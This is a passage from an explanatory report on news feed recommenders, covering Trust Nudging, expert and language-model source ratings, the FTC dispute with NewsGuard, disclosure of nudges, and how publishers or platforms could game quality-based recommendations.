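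The mix of true and false news also affects how people judge what they see. Butler and colleagues cite an experiment by Orchinik and others in which people who saw mostly true items more often mistook false ones for true, while those who saw mostly false items more often mistook true ones for false. Adding good news to a feed, or removing most of the false stories, could therefore make readers slightly more likely to believe the falsehoods that remain.

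Media literacy lessons may need to account for this mix. In another study that Butler and colleagues describe, lessons meant to increase only skepticism or only trust worked best when half the items were true. Lessons meant to increase both worked best when 75 percent were true, which is closer to what people normally see.

### Why nobody has compared the two directly

No published experiment seems to have randomly assigned people from one population to see either more good news or less bad news and then compared what they learned. The closest comparison is between the experiment by Altay and colleagues and the 2020 election experiment, in which removal had no measurable effect on beliefs. But the election experiment ran for three months among American users, while the experiment by Altay and colleagues ran for two weeks in France and Germany and paid people to take part.

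Altay and colleagues point out that many changes to a feed require the platform's cooperation, whereas anyone can ask people to follow a newspaper. Researchers could remove posts without that cooperation by using a browser extension, but only on computers, and in the United States they could no longer rely on Meta's fact-checkers to identify the sources to remove.

What researchers measure can also favor one approach. Removing bad news should mainly reduce false beliefs and adding good news should mainly increase true ones, so a quiz about last week's events will favor added news, while a survey about hoaxes will favor removal. A fair test would need recent stories that are true and recent stories that are false, but the French and German study could not find enough new false ones.

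Such a test would need many participants because the effects are small. A straightforward design would have four groups, with added news, removal, both or neither. Researchers would need around 4,400 people per group for an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of 0.06 standard deviations, about the size of the improvement in telling true stories from false ones. If removal had half that effect, they would need about 17,400 per group to tell the two approaches apart. Accounting for people's answers before the experiment would lower both numbers.

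Testing the heaviest consumers, the people for whom removal does better in the illustration above, would be harder still. Even with the smaller groups, a study would have to screen about 700,000 people to find enough participants among the most exposed 2.5 percent of users. A platform could do this with its own records, but outside researchers would struggle to.

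## Who decides which news is better, and how could the system be abused?

A platform that recommends better news has to judge quality, just as one that demotes poor news does. Trust Nudging needs finer judgments, because it has to find sources slightly better than the ones a reader already follows. That requires ranking all sources, including the many in the middle that are neither good nor terrible, while demoting the worst sources only requires telling them apart from the rest.

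### How raters score a source

NewsGuard's analysts check a website against nine pass-or-fail criteria. According to NewsGuard's *Petition to Quash Civil Investigative Demand* (2026), a legal filing, the company publishes its reasoning and the publisher's comments with each score. At Ad Fontes Media, panels of one left-leaning, one centrist and one right-leaning analyst score a sample of an outlet's articles for reliability and bias, and the company averages the results to get the outlet's score. Media Bias/Fact Check reviews each outlet as a whole, placing it on a left-right scale and grading its factual reporting, partly by counting failed fact-checks.

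In 2023 Hause Lin and colleagues compared six sets of expert ratings of news sites, found that they generally correlated highly, and combined them into scores for 11,520 websites. The scores therefore appear to reflect more than one company's opinion, although experts trained in the same professional norms may share blind spots.

Two raters whose scores are highly correlated can still often disagree about which of two similar sources is better. Suppose their scores follow a bell curve and correlate at 0.8. If one rater scores two sources two standard deviations apart, there is a 97 percent chance that the other agrees on which is better. If the first rater scores them only a quarter of a standard deviation apart, the chance is 59 percent. This is a bigger problem for Trust Nudging, which recommends small steps up in quality, than for gold-standard recommendation, which relies mostly on large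 differences. Trust Nudging could easily recommend a source that another expert considers worse than what the reader has now.

A source's score is also a weak guide to any single article. Suppose that 95 percent of one outlet's articles are accurate, compared with 70 percent of another's, and that a platform shows a random article from each side by side. In 28.5 percent of these pairs, only the better outlet's article is accurate, and in 3.5 percent, only the other outlet's is. In the remaining 68 percent, both are accurate or both are inaccurate, so the reader gains no accuracy by switching. Horne and colleagues call source-level labels "a great start" but want more granular ones, noting that some outlets may be more reliable on certain topics than on others.

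### The legal fight over NewsGuard

The question of who may judge the news has reached US courts. NewsGuard sells its ratings to advertisers as well as readers. An average automated advertising campaign runs on 44,000 websites, far more than an advertiser could inspect. Many advertisers therefore rely on ratings to avoid funding propaganda or hoaxes, so a low score can cost a publisher money.

Andrew Ferguson, now chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), wrote in November 2024 that NewsGuard had "led collusive ad-boycotts" to censor conservative and independent media. According to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings*, the FTC demanded extensive records of NewsGuard's methods, journalism and communications in May 2025. On the same day, it sent a demand to the Global Disinformation Index, which also rates news sites.

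In an antitrust complaint announced in April 2026, the FTC alleged that the largest advertising agencies had colluded since 2018 to set a common "Brand Safety Floor". Websites that carried "misinformation" fell below the floor and risked losing all advertising. The FTC argued that without the agreement, agencies would have competed by offering advertisers different standards. It also alleged that NewsGuard and the Global Disinformation Index had used the misinformation label to cut off funding for disfavored political views.

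WPP, Publicis and Dentsu, the three agencies in that complaint, settled without admitting or denying wrongdoing, according to Campaign Asia's *FTC settles alleged boycott and 'unlawful collusion' between WPP, Publicis and Dentsu*. After Havas later settled too, all six of the largest agencies were under similar FTC orders. The agencies may no longer direct advertising according to a publisher's "adherence to journalistic standards or ethics" unless an advertiser explicitly asks them to.

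NewsGuard considers all of this retaliation for its journalism. In its complaint, NewsGuard (2026) cited a Supreme Court opinion that it is not the government's role to decide "what counts as the right balance of private expression". The company says the FTC revised an earlier order against the agency Omnicom after Newsmax, a conservative outlet, objected that the draft did not cover NewsGuard. NewsGuard scores Newsmax much lower than rivals such as Fox News and National Review. By January 2026, NewsGuard had handed over more than 40,000 pages, and its legal costs had exceeded 28 percent of the revenue from the advertising services under investigation.

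The FTC denies retaliating and says NewsGuard mischaracterized Ferguson's remarks, according to Law360's *NewsGuard Technologies v. Federal Trade Commission et al*. The FTC withdrew its demand for records in April 2026, saying the settlements had resolved the matter. The R Street Institute's *A First Amendment Win* celebrated the withdrawal, but NewsGuard argued that the settlements had made its position worse by cutting it off from more agencies. A federal judge refused to block the FTC's measures because NewsGuard had not shown irreparable harm. NewsGuard appealed, and at a hearing in October the appeals judges also asked its lawyer what harm it had suffered, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders*.

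The case is unlikely to settle whether the ratings are fair, because agencies could illegally collude to use even an accurate rating, and NewsGuard argues that the First Amendment would protect even a biased one. The company answers the charge of bias by noting that Fox News scores higher than MSNBC and the Daily Caller higher than the Daily Kos. A few such pairs prove little, but a lower average for one side's outlets wouldn't prove bias either, since that side may publish more false stories.

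The orders bind advertising agencies, so a social media platform could still use NewsGuard's scores in a recommender. But a rater that loses much of its income may check fewer sites or hesitate to give a powerful publisher a low score. Whatever the FTC's motives, its argument about common standards also has some merit for news feeds. If every platform used the same score, an unfair rating would hurt an outlet on all of them. The settlements let an advertiser choose its own standard, and a platform could similarly let readers choose among several raters.

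### Could a language model do the rating?

A language model could rate every article instead of every outlet, at low cost. Hoq, Facciani and Weninger (2025), in *AI Credibility Signals Outrank Institutions and Engagement in Shaping News Perception*, tested how people respond to such ratings. They showed 1,000 participants 21 political headlines each and asked them to rate, from 0 to 10, how accurate each one seemed and how likely they would be to share it. One group saw ChatGPT's verdict on each headline, from "accurate" to "inaccurate". A second group saw labels from the news aggregator Ground News, a third saw the same labels reversed, and a control group saw no rating.

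Despite the paper's title, the Ground News labels raised perceived accuracy the most, with ChatGPT close behind. ChatGPT increased people's willingness to share headlines more than Ground News did, and it had a similar effect on liberals, moderates and conservatives. Conservatives gave the Ground News labels less weight, and the labels made them less willing to share headlines. The number of likes and comments shown with a headline had no significant effect.

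The comparison was not quite fair to institutions, because Ground News labels describe political bias, not reliability. A NewsGuard reliability score next to each headline would have been more comparable to ChatGPT's verdict.

Participants also rated only how accurate a headline seemed, so the experiment measured whether the labels persuaded them, not whether they judged the news better. They trusted headlines that ChatGPT called accurate and doubted those it called inaccurate. This helps when ChatGPT is right, but an error that persuades people across the political spectrum may do more damage than an error by an institution that half of them ignore. The reversed labels weakened or reversed people's tendency to believe headlines from their own side, which suggests that people responded to the labels even when the labels were wrong.

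A model that rates breaking news would also have to look up what happened, mostly in reports by the outlets it is supposed to rate. If it gives established outlets more weight, it is using an unpublished source rating. A publisher can answer a NewsGuard analyst's questions and have its comments published. With a language model, the company that runs the recommender would have to create a similar process for publishers, record each rating and the model version that produced it, and let a person correct mistakes.

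### Steering readers without telling them

Horne and colleagues worry that readers may see filtering and demotion as "partisan paternalism", but critics can make the same charge against nudges. A platform that quietly arranges someone's feed to get them to read better news is managing their reading without their consent. A removal is more drastic, but people can find out about it and contest it. The EU's Digital Services Act, for example, requires platforms to give users reasons for removing or demoting their posts and to handle complaints. An outlet that loses readers because the platform recommended a competitor has no decision to appeal, and the readers may never know that they were steered.

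This charge also applies to silent demotion. It applies less when Trust Nudging shows the better article next to the original, because the reader can see both and choose. The charge is stronger when the platform uses the trust cost to place articles in an ordinary feed, where the reader can't tell a recommendation meant to improve their reading from any other post.

Thaler and Sunstein would reply that every feed has some order, so a platform may as well choose one that benefits its readers. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks an engagement-based feed is neutral, but it doesn't make every purpose equally acceptable. Although a chronological feed also influences what people read, nobody designed it to change what a particular reader trusts.

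Disclosure is a better answer. A platform could write under a recommended article that its source is rated higher than those the reader usually sees, name the rater and offer a button to turn such suggestions off. Telling people about a nudge doesn't necessarily stop it from working. In the Facebook menu experiment by Braghieri and colleagues, people chose more reliable pages only when they could see the ratings. Readers of conspiracy sites may react differently. They might find "similar to what you read" a more acceptable reason than "rated higher", but a platform that showed only the first reason would again be hiding the nudge's purpose.

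### Following the reader's own wishes

The charge of paternalism is much weaker if readers have asked for better news. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) interviewed 20 Americans aged 18 to 24 who said they wanted high-quality content but often engaged with low-quality posts. The participants blamed the platforms for ranking posts by engagement.

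Kim and colleagues then asked each participant to design a news feed for an imaginary person. The participants made feeds of higher quality than one built to maximize engagement, and found them more satisfying. They weighed accuracy and diversity against entertainment and relevance, and considered the imaginary person's social circumstances.

This modestly supports the idea that a better feed can be what people want. The researchers excluded four people who showed no gap between their wishes and their behavior, so the study doesn't measure how common the gap is. Participants were also designing a feed for someone else, and people may pick more serious news for an imaginary stranger than for themselves.

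A more basic difficulty is that readers who want accurate news may disagree about which news is accurate. Kim and colleagues used NewsGuard's ratings to measure quality. A regular reader of Infowars who asks for accurate news may mean Infowars, and a platform that responds with Politico is following NewsGuard's judgment rather than the reader's. Readers' stated wishes can justify a platform's search for better news, but the platform still needs a rater whom the reader accepts.

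Readers' wishes also have to compete with their clicks. The news recommender that Liu and colleagues tested shows how a system can combine the two:

score = λ · predicted liking + (1 − λ) · (topic match + stance match) / 2

Predicted liking comes from the articles a person has voted up or down. The two matches measure how well an article fits the topics and political stance the person has set with sliders. The parameter λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much past behavior counts. Suppose one article has a predicted liking of 0.8 and matches of 0.2, and another has a predicted liking of 0.5 and matches of 0.9. The second article ranks higher only if λ is below 0.7. A platform could advertise its sliders and still set λ at 0.95, so that they hardly affect the feed. To give users real control, it would have to publish λ or let readers set it too.

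The sliders showed people which interests the system had inferred, and this made users more aware that their recommendations lacked variety. But users steered toward less politically diverse news with or without the sliders. Many who moved away from the extremes settled in the center and saw fewer views from either side. Liu and colleagues gathered their data in 2021 and measured political stance, not reliability. A slider for source quality would need to be tested separately, and it would help only readers who choose to use it.

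### One owner, two outlets

Horne and colleagues foresee a more deliberate abuse, in which a malicious publisher could run both an extreme outlet and a "middle quality" one, and the recommender would lead readers from the first to the second. The platform's operators would believe they were improving people's reading, but those readers would still be getting news from the same owner.

The formula makes this fairly easy. The second outlet can get close to the extreme outlet's readers on the map just by copying articles from outlets they already follow and leaning the same way politically. It also needs a higher quality score than these readers' average, which was 0.075 for User A, the simulated Infowars reader. NewsGuard gives 25 of its 100 points for disclosing ownership, labeling advertising, and naming editors and writers. An outlet could earn these points in an afternoon without changing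 its articles, which would give it a score of 0.25. In the simulation, a flag from Media Bias/Fact Check or Open Sources would have reduced this to 0, but only if one of them had already reviewed the outlet.

An unrated outlet may gain even more from gaming the system. Horne and colleagues gave each unrated outlet the average score of its neighbors on the map, and an outlet can choose its neighbors by choosing whom to copy. If it copies from three conspiracy sites scoring 0, 0 and 0.1 and three reliable outlets scoring 0.9, 0.95 and 1, its own score is 0.49. Averaging was harmless in a simulation, but a real recommender should not recommend unrated outlets at all.

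Several other checks could help, though a determined owner could get around most of them.

| Check | What it would catch | How the owner could respond |
|---|---|---|
| Require outlets to name their owner, and never recommend one outlet to readers of another with the same owner | Owners who use their own name | Register the second outlet in someone else's name |
| Look for shared text, advertising accounts and servers | Outlets run from the same office | Rewrite the articles and keep the accounts separate |
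| Recommend only sources above a fixed score | Outlets that pass only the easy criteria | Meet the harder criteria as well |
| Review a random sample of articles every few months | Outlets that behave well only until they have a rating | Publish falsehoods rarely, or save them for an election |
| Measure what readers follow later | Outlets that send readers back to the extreme one | Keep the readers on the middling outlet |

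Random review needs a fairly large sample. If 5 percent of an outlet's articles are false, a reviewer who checks 20 at random has a 64 percent chance of finding at least one. With 60 articles the chance rises to 95 percent.

Shared text is an unreliable sign that an outlet is a front for an extreme one, because Trust Nudging deliberately looks for outlets that resemble the ones a reader knows. An honest outlet that could serve as a step toward better news may look much like a front. A minimum score could also exclude useful outlets. A minimum just above 60 on NewsGuard's scale would keep out every site that fails the criteria on both false content and responsible reporting. But it would also rule out Freedom Bunker, which scores 0.3, and most of the other small steps that make Trust Nudging different from gold-standard recommendation.

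Measuring what readers do later is probably the best check because it doesn't require knowing who owns each outlet. A platform could recommend an outlet to a random half of eligible readers and compare the two halves after three months. If the readers who got the recommendation don't follow better sources than the others, the platform should stop recommending the outlet. This would also rule out honest outlets that don't lead readers to better sources. However, the platform would have to track what people read, and some readers who distrust the platform would object to the tracking more than to the recommendation.

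The platform or a government could abuse the system too. Small changes in quality scores would be enough to move readers toward a friendly outlet, and no publisher would see the sudden fall in traffic that often reveals a demotion. Outside auditors would need access to the scores, every change to them, and a record of which outlets the system recommended to whom.

### What publishers would learn

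Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that research on feeds has focused too much on whether they change individual users' beliefs. People who post also learn from ranking what gets attention, and this gradually changes what there is to read. The 2020 election experiment altered too few feeds to detect this effect. The article is a commentary, not a new study, but its argument applies to any ranking rule, including one based on quality.

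Horne and colleagues expect their model to encourage publishers to improve, since an outlet that does so can gain readers. Their formula supports this only in part. An outlet that raises its score from 0.3 to 0.9 becomes eligible for recommendation to many more people. For User A, however, the model picks the source with the lowest trust cost among those scoring above 0.075, whether that source scores 0.08 or 0.9. A publisher interested mainly in conspiracy readers therefore has no reason to raise its score further once it passes 0.075.

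A rule that multiplied the gain in quality by the chance of acceptance would reward improvement more consistently. For User A, Freedom Bunker would score (0.3 − 0.075) × 0.967, or about 0.22. If it doubled its quality to 0.6 and stayed equally acceptable, it would score 0.51. A source with a quality of 0.9 would outrank Freedom Bunker at its current quality as long as User A had more than a 26 percent chance of accepting it. The rule would also make an owner's cheap, middling outlet less likely to rank first. But it depends more heavily on accurate estimates of acceptance, which nobody has yet.

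Even then, publishers might improve only what raters can easily see. Naming an owner or adding a corrections page costs little, while checking stories costs money and may mean dropping the ones that attract the most readers. Readers do benefit from knowing who owns an outlet, but a platform that rewarded every additional point equally would probably get mostly cheap changes first. It could reduce this problem by giving credit for transparency only after an outlet has met the standard for accuracy, and by judging accuracy on randomly chosen articles.

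### False stories without a warning

Horne and colleagues concede that readers would still see false stories without a warning. How many they see depends on how long they take to reach better sources. Suppose User A reads ten articles a day and receives one recommendation a day, and the share of false articles falls steadily from 30 percent to zero over the simulation's 54 steps. User A would still read about 81 false articles. If real readers took ten times as long, the number would be about 810.

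At the belief rates Clayton and colleagues measured, "Rated false" warning tags would reduce User A's false beliefs from about 23 to 13 over the 81 articles. The real benefit would be smaller, because fact-checkers never see most false stories and a committed reader may respond less to tags than the average participant did.

A platform can combine tags with recommendations, but the tags might make some readers less willing to trust the recommender. Horne and colleagues leave open how their model should work alongside a platform's other policies. The right combination probably depends on how much harm a story could do. They give the example of a parent who decides against vaccinating a child because of false information and learns of the mistake only when the child falls ill. A gradual improvement in the parent's reading could easily come too late, so a platform that knows such a story is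 false has good reason to attach a warning or demote it immediately, even if some readers then trust the recommender less.
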